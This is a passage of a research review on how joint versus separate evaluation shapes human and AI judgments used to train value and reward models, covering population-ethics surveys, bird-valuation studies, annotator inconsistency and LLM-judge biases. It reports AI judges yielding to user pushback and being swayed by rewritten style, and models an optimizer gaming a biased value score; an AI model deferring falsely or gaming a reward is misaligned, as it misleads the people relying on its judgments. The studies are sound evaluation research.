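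Everyone saw all three outcomes together, so the survey can't show how people would judge each one separately. The people who found extinction uniquely bad and the people who didn't ranked the outcomes identically, and would presumably make the same choice between any two of them. Only the question about the differences between outcomes distinguished the two groups, so a value model trained only on choices between outcomes would miss their disagreement.

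### Judging one world or comparing two

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people value populations. What participants had in front of them varied:

| Experiments | What participants judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b, 1c | One world alone | Clearly more than half its people must be happy for it to be worth having |
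| 2a, 2b | One world, before and after it gains a person | A happy person improves it about as much as an unhappy person worsens it |
| 3a | Two worlds together, equally happy but different in size | People prefer more happy people, up to a point, and fewer unhappy people |
| 3b | Two worlds together, with equal total happiness | People prefer the smaller world with the higher average |
| 3c | Two worlds together, one with a higher average and one with a higher total | People give weight to both |
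| 3d | Two worlds together, one with extra people who are less extreme | People mostly prefer the better average |

In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so experiment 1c used mild feelings and described them as exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%, which is what people would choose if they gave suffering no extra weight.

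In Experiments 2a and 2b, participants rated how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). In 2a, adding an extremely happy person to a million people with neutral lives scored 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, both about equally far from the midpoint of 4. Each participant in 2a rated both additions. In 2b, each rated only one, and the ratings were still symmetrical.

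Suffering therefore seemed to outweigh happiness when people judged a whole world, but not when they judged a change to one. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks Caviola and colleagues missed one explanation for this apparent contradiction. They had asked only what would make a world positive overall. Suppose someone calls a world positive when 60% of its people are happy, negative when 60% are unhappy, and neither in between. That person weighs happiness and suffering equally, but their answer would suggest that they give suffering more weight. Asking some participants what would make a world negative overall would test this explanation.

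The answers also depend on whether people have to act. A reader's comment on Caviola's forum post about the research, *The psychology of population ethics*, describes a pilot in which people could push a button to create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant wanted at least 1,000 happy people in it, a ratio of 100 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 in the first experiment. This is more than a framing effect, because the person who pushes the button is responsible for the suffering.

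### Average happiness against total happiness

In experiment 3a, two worlds had the same happiness per person, but one had ten times as many people. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger world and 4 is no preference, happy worlds averaged 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The average fell to 4.33 for 1 million against 10 million, and to 3.71 for 1 billion against 10 billion, a slight preference for the smaller world. Participants had accepted that neither world would suffer from overpopulation and that both had several Earth-like planets, but some still mentioned crowding in their comments, so raters may consider problems that a description rules out.

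Experiment 3b compared a world of 4,000 people at a happiness of +60 with one of 6,000 people at +40, on a scale from −100 to +100. Total happiness is 240,000 in both worlds, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier one.

In experiment 3c, participants compared a larger world with one that always had 1,000 people at +100. When the larger world had 100,000 people, participants preferred it at +90, were roughly indifferent at +70, and preferred the smaller world when the larger one was at +50. Raising the larger population at +50 from 100,000 to 1 billion barely increased preference for it. On a scale where 7 is a definite preference for the larger world, the average rating rose from 2.71 to 2.91 among people told to answer quickly, and from 3.28 to 3.55 among people told to think hard.

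Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum average, and that no number of extra people can make up for falling below it. If so, the flat response reflects a moral view rather than a failure to notice the numbers. They also mention evaluability, since people can easily see that +90 is close to the top of the scale, but few could say whether a total of 9,000,000 is good. Showing the worlds side by side doesn't solve that problem, because participants see the population and the average but have to work out the total themselves.

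The dinnerware study suggested that people who rate a future on its own might mark it down for mixing excellent lives with merely good ones. In Experiment 3d, people also marked down a mixed world when they compared it directly with another. One world had 1,000 people at +100, and the other had an extra 1,000 less happy people. When the extra people were at +10, the average rating was 2.71 with quick answers and 3.39 with careful thought, where anything below 4 favours the world without them. On average, participants favoured the larger world only when the extra people were at +90.

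In the unhappy version, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000, because the extra people raised the average. But when the experimenters then asked in general terms, participants said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than average. They also said it was good for new happy people to come into existence, even if they were less happy than average.

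This looks like a joint-separate reversal, but the general question also left out the numbers, asked about adding people instead of comparing two worlds, and always came second. Any of these differences could have caused the change. If the mode of evaluation caused it, the effect was the opposite of the one in the dinnerware study, where people valued the larger set less when they judged the sets separately.

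### What the evaluators doubted

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked Bruers and an anonymous experimental economist to evaluate the population study. In *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the economist finds the results valuable but thinks a framework based only on happiness and suffering leaves out much of what makes lives go well.

Reinstein, who summarises both evaluations, reports that the economist also questions whether the answers express moral intuitions or just random behaviour within a framework that participants don't share. In experiment 3b, only 47% of participants recognised that the two worlds had equal totals. The total was calculated correctly by 35% for the happy worlds and about 26% for the unhappy ones. More than a third gave one person's happiness as the total for the whole population.

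Random answers would average close to the midpoint of 4, but the average answer for the happy worlds was 2.28. People who got all the arithmetic right showed the same pattern, so at least some participants preferred the higher average when they knew the totals were equal. Many of the others may never have thought about totals, so their answers can't show that they considered totals and gave them less weight.

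The economist adds that participants had never chosen between populations and had nothing at stake. Both problems affect every condition, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. Another objection in the evaluation is that an average should not be treated as what "people believe". In experiment 1c, the average was 62%, but 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

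Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations are available. Researchers could test this by asking whether people still prefer world A to world B once world C becomes an option. This would extend the question of joint and separate evaluation from one alternative to several.

Reinstein's summary doesn't include a reply from Caviola and colleagues. But one of the researchers made some of the same points in the comments on *The psychology of population ethics*, writing that most people have never thought about these questions and that their reactions are often inconsistent and depend on framing. The researcher added that people tend to revise their opinions after reasoning more carefully.

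### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence that people ignore quantity comes from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked visitors to two shopping malls in Georgia what they would pay to protect migratory waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. Each person read that covering the ponds with wire nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, with about 400 people for each number. Nobody saw more than one number, so this was separate evaluation.

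| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by only 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the answers, including protests and extreme amounts, but other rules for excluding answers led to much the same conclusion. Exxon commissioned the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected officials to use this kind of survey to estimate the damage. The company therefore had an interest in showing the method's weaknesses, though one of the researchers says Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how they carried out the studies.

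Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that the questionnaire also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who focused on the percentages would have seen three small benefits. Carson also blames hurried interviews in shopping malls and a few very large answers. After trimming the most extreme payments, he found a significant but modest effect of quantity, with estimates that imply a rise from about $47 when almost no birds are saved to $64 when 2% are. He concedes that the bird survey should probably still count as evidence of insensitivity.

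Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They found that the number of birds had no significant effect, but Carson found one by testing specifically whether payments rose with the number. His equation implies that people would pay about twice as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000.

Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing and their payments differed by a statistically significant amount. The studies covered drinking water, hospital waiting times and wilderness areas, among other things. This is good evidence against the claim that survey answers never depend on quantity. But a statistically significant difference can still be tiny, and Carson stresses that economic theory predicts only that people won't pay less for more of something they want, not how much more they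 will pay. Because people have limited incomes, there is no reason to expect payments to rise a hundredfold, from $80 to $8,000.

Economists still disagree about how large the response to quantity should be. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replies to Desvousges and two co-authors. Whitehead (2024) continues a related dispute with the same three economists about whether people's payments for the parts of a programme should add up to what they would pay for the whole. Newer data haven't settled the matter. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) examined payments to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its main analysis gave an ambiguous result.

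Some apparent insensitivity comes from disbelief. In one study on Carson's list, people valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because saving every farm seemed implausible. Raters might likewise give a nearly perfect future a lower rating because they doubt it could happen, and a value model trained on those ratings would then undervalue that future.

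### What side-by-side presentation changes

When the same people value several quantities, they almost always give higher values to larger ones, according to Carson. Critics reply that people who see 2,000 and then 200,000 birds know the second answer should be higher and may raise it just to be consistent, in which case their answers show only that they can tell which number is larger.

Carson gives a counterexample from a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first but the third much less than either, even though more water would cost more. The third rise would have toppled many of the rock towers the lake is famous for, so people were judging the effects of each rise and not just giving higher values to more water. But the survey described those effects, whereas a question that only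 raises the number of birds or people gives no such explanation.

Comparison therefore seems to help people rank quantities correctly more than it helps them judge how much the difference matters. In the experiment with 100,000 and 1 billion people at +50, people responded only weakly to size even though they saw both worlds and the same people answered both versions. The bird surveys can't provide a direct comparison because no group saw all three quantities together.

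Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Caviola and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned people to judge the same futures together or separately, so their results don't show whether comparison would improve such judgments. A good first test would use the worlds from experiment 3d in Hsee's three-group design, with two groups rating one world each and a third rating both. A second version could describe daily life in each world as well as giving its numbers, since raters may find it easier to picture a day in someone's life than a happiness level of +50.

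## Tests on the human and machine feedback used to train AI

Developers who collect feedback to train AI encounter many of the same effects, although they usually ask for judgments of a chatbot's answers rather than of possible futures. Human annotators gave the early feedback, and language models now often replace them.

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 13 online workers rated single AI answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal. Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The table shows how the two methods matched up on 500 pairs:

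| Separate ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives the disagreement as 58%, which appears to be the figure for an AI judge rather than for humans.) In 45.0% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. In only 14.2% did the ratings favour one answer and the comparisons the other. These reversals were about a third of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner. If the two methods were unrelated, the share would be about half.

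Some of the disagreement probably came from using different people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie called by only one side as half a match. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). Switching from comparisons to ratings therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching to another worker. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table pools three workers on each side, which should remove some individual error. Still, the 59.4% is weaker evidence than it first appears that the response scale affected judgments.

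In a smaller test, workers still rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the only change was that they saw both answers in a pair together. The resulting rankings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing a second answer can affect ratings even when nobody has to choose between the two. But Bansal and colleagues don't separate ties from reversals here, or report how often two sets of separate ratings would disagree.

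The paper's explanation of the disagreement is also unsettled. According to its summary, people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. But in the paper's detailed example, the workers who compared the answers liked the denser one, and those who rated it marked it down for being dense.

The method of asking also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, the small model won 33.9% of the time without any picking, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the gains from picking were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings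 and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons, so the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make use of the fact that people's judgments depend on how they are asked. Their participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game, where the player loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. A person can judge a route by the points collected so far, as most training methods assume people do, or by how good the driver's decisions were. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal does well by the first standard but badly by the second.

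Changing only the question moved people's answers towards the standard the experimenters intended, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Showing people the relevant calculations, or training them to apply one standard, worked better. But in a follow-up, people trained on one task failed to apply one of the standards to a new task, possibly because they were tired.

Raters who compare possible futures face the same ambiguity. A century of great comfort that uses up every resource could be pleasant to live through but leave civilisation in a terrible position. If the question is just "Which future is better?", each rater has to decide whether to judge the century itself or what comes after it, and the value model is trained on their answers with no record of which they judged.

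The question people are asked can affect how AI models compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had people rank chatbot replies to someone in difficulty by what that person would want now, and again by what would help in the longer term. The 159 participants ranked a specially trained model about level with the original on the first question but ahead of it on the second. In an earlier round with 178 people, three models trained to imitate human advice beat the original in only about a quarter of rankings, whichever question people were answering. Answering the two questions differently isn't inconsistent, because they ask for different things. But a dataset that recorded only which reply people preferred would have missed the specially trained model's advantage.

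### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing collections of feedback. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers think such ratings reflect no preference, since a greeting contains so little to like or dislike.

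Ghafouri and colleagues initially flagged 136 pairs of PRISM ratings as inconsistent, but only 65 of these involved identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same chatbot. Rating two different answers differently is not a contradiction. The 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average, which is a lot, but they had been selected for differing by at least 15, so they can't show how common such contradictions are.

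The other collection, PluriHarms, gives better evidence on wording. In it, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing:

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
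| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two pairs produced similar numbers of large contradictions but very different shifts in the average rating. For the app, people's ratings changed in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, more of the changes went in one direction, so the averages differed by 14.9 points. A value model trained on these ratings would learn almost no false difference between the app wordings, but it would learn that one wording of the reactor request is much less harmful than the other.

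The gap between the two versions of the reactor question may not be purely a framing effect. One version is about how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second sounds more like a question from a plant manager under pressure and less like one from a saboteur. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

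Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which 15 people rated both wordings of two requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. With so few people and only two pairs, the survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

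Ghafouri and colleagues examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They scored each person's inconsistency by how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. The less consistent half rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Random error would leave the two halves with the same average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

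The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect. The underlying simulation compared the majority verdicts of groups of five annotators with those of groups drawn from everyone. Using only consistent annotators changed 17 verdicts, and using only inconsistent ones changed 11. If the 18.6% adds the two together, as it seems to, using only consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates mild requests from severe ones will give more varied ratings than one who condemns them all, so filtering by this measure might remove some of the most discerning annotators and keep the strictest. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether the filtered data would train a better reward model. A safer filter would use repeated questions, as the studies of sacrificial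 dilemmas and kidney patients did.

### Choices that people don't recognise

Keswani and colleagues suggested collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) casts doubt on how much can be learned from those reasons. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the answer they had picked. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected.

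Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for another. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of swaps. In a later study of moral attitudes, they missed about 67%, which suggests that people notice more swaps when they already hold a view.

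The 91% partly reflects reluctance to object. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick afterwards despite never objecting during the task. The page asked participants to explain the choice but not to confirm it, and some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. Many of the pairs were probably also close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and people easily forget which of two similar answers they preferred. Wu also swapped labels in training data to see how reward models respond. The human experiment shows that a rater can give a fluent and specific reason for a choice they never made, but it doesn't measure how many real labels are wrong.

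### Separate scores or comparisons from AI judges

Earlier parts of a conversation can influence a language model's judgments. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and then calmly and falsely told them that they had picked the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Many may have recognized the error by rereading their earlier explanation. When the models had given a choice without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in one it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Developers can avoid this kind of order effect by starting a new conversation for every judgment.

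An AI judge can score items separately or compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, favour separate scores. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of comparisons. When the judge scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, the rewriting changed which answer scored higher in only about 9% of cases. The pattern was similar in all four judges, which ranged from small to fairly large models.

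Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found comparisons to be less reliable than they look. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, a judge departed from its usual verdict 13.6% of the time, close to the 12–14% that Boerstler and colleagues found when people chose between evenly matched kidney patients. The judges often picked a winner even when they rated the two answers almost equally. When they scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Rewording the instructions also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

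Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be steadier. The separate scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a slightly worse one. Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote over 11 repeated comparisons would usually give the same verdict as 50, and so would repeat any bias in it.

Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that two AI judges agreed more when they compared replies directly than when they scored them separately. The judges assessed how closely a chatbot's reply matched a human reply to the same person, in how comforting or challenging it was and in how far it supported the person's own realistic decision. They either scored each reply separately on these qualities or compared it directly with the human reply. The correlation between the two judges' preferences among six replies to the same situation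 was 0.36 with separate scores and 0.71 with direct comparison. The judges agreed on which of two replies was closer to the human one 75% of the time with separate scores and 88% with direct comparison.

Evaluability theory could explain these conflicting results. In one of their datasets, Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as using three paragraphs and including certain words. A judge can check that without seeing another answer. When both answers follow the instructions, comparing them adds only a difference in style. But there is no obvious scale for how comforting a reply is, so the human reply gives the judge a standard it would otherwise lack.

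The studies also measured success differently. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant changes altered a verdict, while Kumar and colleagues tested whether two judges agreed. Two judges that both favor confident prose could agree more often in comparisons and both be wrong. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. When the answers in the formatting test were equally good, separate scores came close to this, with ties in 85–93% of cases compared with 2–7% in comparisons, but ties were the correct result there. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive, separate scores still identified the better one about as reliably as before, while comparisons did much worse.

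This partly contradicts what Li and Hsee found in people. Their participants gave more weight to attributes they would be reluctant to defend when judging options separately, whereas these AI judges gave more weight to irrelevant style when comparing options. Results on when comparison helps people may therefore not apply to the models that replace them. The difference may arise because AI judges lack the human worry about having to justify a choice.

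An AI judge's ranking of two options can also depend on a third option. Tripathi and colleagues had two older Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had the models rank the set again. The models reversed their ranking of the other two answers in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the replacement appeared first or last. Bruers expects people to react similarly when a third population becomes available.

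### Amounts judged alone and in a list

Only one of these studies came close to testing language models on the full contrast between joint and separate evaluation. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Each amount had its own prompt in separate evaluation, while all the amounts appeared in one list in joint evaluation. In a third condition, the model rated one amount at a time but could see its earlier ratings.

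Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a formula in which the strength of feeling is proportional to

amount^ρ

If ρ is 1, twice the money produces twice the feeling. If ρ is close to 0, all amounts feel nearly the same. Two models completed every condition, and a second experiment used percentage changes in the price of a stock:

| Condition | ρ for amounts of money | ρ for changes in a stock |
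|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

A prize of £12 is 60 times as large as one of £0.20. With ρ at 0.2, the model's rating of the larger prize is only 2.3 times its rating of the smaller one, but with ρ at 0.95 it is 49 times. The middle row supports Hsee's view that joint and separate evaluation are two ends of a continuum, since the models behaved as though they were partly comparing when their earlier answers were visible.

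When rating each item separately, both models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in this task. This bias disappeared when the models rated items in lists, except that one model rated losses slightly more strongly when judging sums of money.

The models may have produced the almost straight line in joint evaluation by spreading the numbers in the list across the scale, rather than by valuing the amounts correctly. If the list had included a prize of £1,000, they would probably have rated £12 much lower, as range-frequency theory predicts for people. The models were also reporting feelings about small sums, not judging how good an outcome is. With those cautions, the result suggests that an AI judge might barely distinguish a million deaths from a billion when scoring futures separately, but might rate a billion almost a thousand times worse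 when given both in a list.

### Bias that counterbalancing hides

AI judges can also favour whichever option comes first or second. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair of answers in both orders and required it to pick one each time. In 47.1% of pairs, it picked the same position both times, so its choice changed with the order. They labelled these pairs "equal", although the judge never called the two answers equally good. Yagubyan reports a bias towards the first answer in one of two judges, but describes the order as random in one place and fixed in another. If it was fixed, the judge may have preferred the answers themselves rather than their position.

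*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found the same problem in questions that are closer to rated futures. Nine models were given 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict and no rule decides between them. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, and the options swapped letters halfway through. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, 20 in each order. Each option therefore got exactly half the choices, as it would from a perfectly balanced judge.

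Pooling answers across orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can hide a model's tendency to choose the same letter whichever order the options appear in. On all 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders, and Opus did so on 11. An indifferent model would do this by chance on about six.

The bias depended heavily on how the experimenters ran the models. Opus gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas when they used Anthropic's command-line tool, 39% when they connected to the model directly, and 22% when they also let it reason before answering. DeepSeek did so on 100% of dilemmas through a different client that limited its answer budget, and on 22% through a direct connection with reasoning allowed. As these shares fell, both models also began to show clear preferences. Won and colleagues don't treat these preferences as the models' true values,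 but the results show that the models had appeared neutral earlier because of how they were run.

An answer based on position gives no information about the options, even with counterbalancing. Developers should therefore report how often a judge picks the same letter in both orders, and treat those answers as missing rather than as evidence of indifference.

### Testing an AI judge's sensitivity to quantity

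In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrowed tests from the economics of stated preferences, the field that produced the surveys on birds in oil ponds. These economists can't check an answer against a true value, so they check whether it changes when it should. For example, a programme should lose support as its price rises, and people should value a larger benefit at least as much as a smaller one it includes.

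Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for an improvement that would raise its taxes for five years, by an amount that ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year. The models saw one policy at a time, so this was separate evaluation.

Two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, failed the simplest test. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, whatever the tax. GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000. When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the highest acceptable tax, both models' typical answers were far below $3,000. This resembles the way people's judgments reverse between response scales, but the yes-or-no answers may also reflect a tendency to answer yes, since Alexander and Kling did not swap the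 order of the two options.

Two somewhat stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they valued an improvement across a whole region less than the same improvement in the household's local area, which is part of that region. As with the dinnerware, a judge that sees one option at a time can value the whole less than one of its parts. Only one of the five reversals was statistically significant under a second method of estimation, which put the region at $919 and the local area at $1,620.

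The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score. But passing requires only that the value doesn't fall. These are the estimated yearly payments for improving water quality by one level, for a household earning $75,000:

| Judge | Local area | Whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 |
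| People in the original survey | $316 | $300 |

The region is about 25 times the size of the local area, yet both models' valuations of it were only 27% higher. People valued the two about equally, but their local areas varied in size, so the human figures are a rough comparison. A small increase is not a mistake here, because a household has good reason to care mostly about nearby water. A small increase would be harder to defend in a judgment of how good a future is overall, if people far away count as much as people nearby.

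### From chatbot answers to futures

The results on position probably transfer best to comparisons of futures, because a pair of futures has the same format as the dilemmas Won and colleagues used and also has no agreed right answer. Their findings suggest that the risk of position bias is greatest when a developer saves money by having the judge reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

Style could be a bigger problem when judging futures than when judging chatbot answers, because the way a future is described has no effect on the people who would live in it. A judge has some reason to consider the style of a chatbot answer, since it affects how useful the answer is to the reader. If one language model writes the optimistic scenarios in confident prose and another writes the rest, a value model could learn to reward confident prose. Developers can test for this as Tripathi and colleagues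 did, by rewriting the description of the less preferred future without changing any events and counting how often the preference reverses.

It is harder to decide whether to collect separate scores or comparisons, because judges need a comparison to assess some qualities of a future, such as its population, but not others, such as freedom. One compromise, suggested by Kumar and colleagues' method, is to compare every future with the same reference, such as the world today. No future would then benefit from being compared with a worse one. But the reference would influence the scores. Judges might treat all populations larger than today's alike, or count every departure from present customs as a loss. Using two or three references would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

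The error rates shouldn't be applied to choices between futures, because Yagubyan selected close pairs and Wu's participants read short answers that they had little reason to remember. A choice between extinction and a flourishing civilisation should be much more stable. Two chatbot answers are often close because they differ little in quality, but two futures may be close because each is far better than the other in one important respect. Raters might waver just as much between those futures, but they would care a great deal about which was better.

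Developers can also check many chatbot answers against the facts, or run the code a chatbot wrote. They can't check a rating of a distant future this way, so Alexander and Kling's approach is especially useful there. It needs only agreement about what should and shouldn't change a judgment. A judge that passes such tests is coherent but may not share human values. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed, but their estimates of what cleaner water is worth averaged about four and six times the human estimates.

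## Mathematical models of how each effect enters a value model

Training boils many answers down to one score, so an effect on individual answers matters to a value model only if some of it survives averaging. A simple way to see what survives is to split each answer into three parts:

answer = value + bias + noise

The value belongs to the future itself, the bias comes from the presentation, and the noise varies at random from one answer to the next. As the number of answers grows, the noise in the average rating shrinks towards zero and the score settles at the value plus the average bias. If that average bias is the same for every future, it raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking alone. If it differs between futures, the model can't tell it apart from value. (The formula takes for granted that people have a value to report, which Slovic would dispute.)

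Judgments of the trolley dilemmas that Wiegmann and colleagues presented in two orders have a bias of this second kind. People who judged a single case rated diverting the train 2.50 points above pushing a person, but the gap averaged 1.22 points across the two orders. A model trained on the balanced data would learn about half the single-case gap.

### A hard attribute at a tenth of its weight

In this invented example, each future has one attribute that is easy to judge, e, such as how free its people are, and one that is hard to judge, h, such as how long its civilisation lasts. Raters value each future at e + h when they see two side by side, but at e + kh when they see one alone. The weight k is below 1 because raters can't judge h well without a comparison.

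| Future | e | h | Joint value, e + h | Separate value, e + 0.1h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 |
| J | 6 | 7 | 13 | 6.7 |

J wins in joint evaluation, but S wins in separate evaluation. The separate ratings are 8 + 2k for S and 6 + 7k for J, so they tie at k = 0.4 and S wins at any lower k.

More ratings don't help, because a larger dataset just produces the separate ranking more reliably. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3, S has the higher average about 87% of the time with 10 separate ratings of each future, and more than 99.9% of the time with 100.

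A developer could easily overlook the problem. If e and h are independent across futures and normally distributed with the same spread, 78% of pairs have the same order under joint and separate values. The order differs only for pairs in which one future is better on e and the other is better on h. Using the separate score to pick the best future from a fixed list would still achieve, on average, 77% of the gain in joint value that comes from using the joint score.

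The damage is much greater if the system can redesign futures to raise their scores. The separate score rises whenever the system gives up less than ten units of h for each unit of e it gains. Starting from J, it could give up all 7 units of h to raise e from 6 to 6.8. The separate score would rise from 6.7 to 6.8, while the joint value would fall from 13 to 6.8.

The joint value could still be wrong. Distinction bias, the tendency to exaggerate differences that stand out side by side, could make the joint weight on h too high. If people would give h a weight of 0.3 after living with the consequences, S is the better future (8.6 to 8.1), and a model trained on joint values would make the opposite mistake.

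Mixing joint and separate evaluations doesn't settle which future is better either. If a share p of the scores for each future comes from joint evaluation and the rest from separate evaluation, the model's weight on h is 0.1 + 0.9p. The model ranks J above S once p exceeds one third, so its ranking depends on the mix of data the developer chooses.

### Position bias shrinks gaps but keeps their direction

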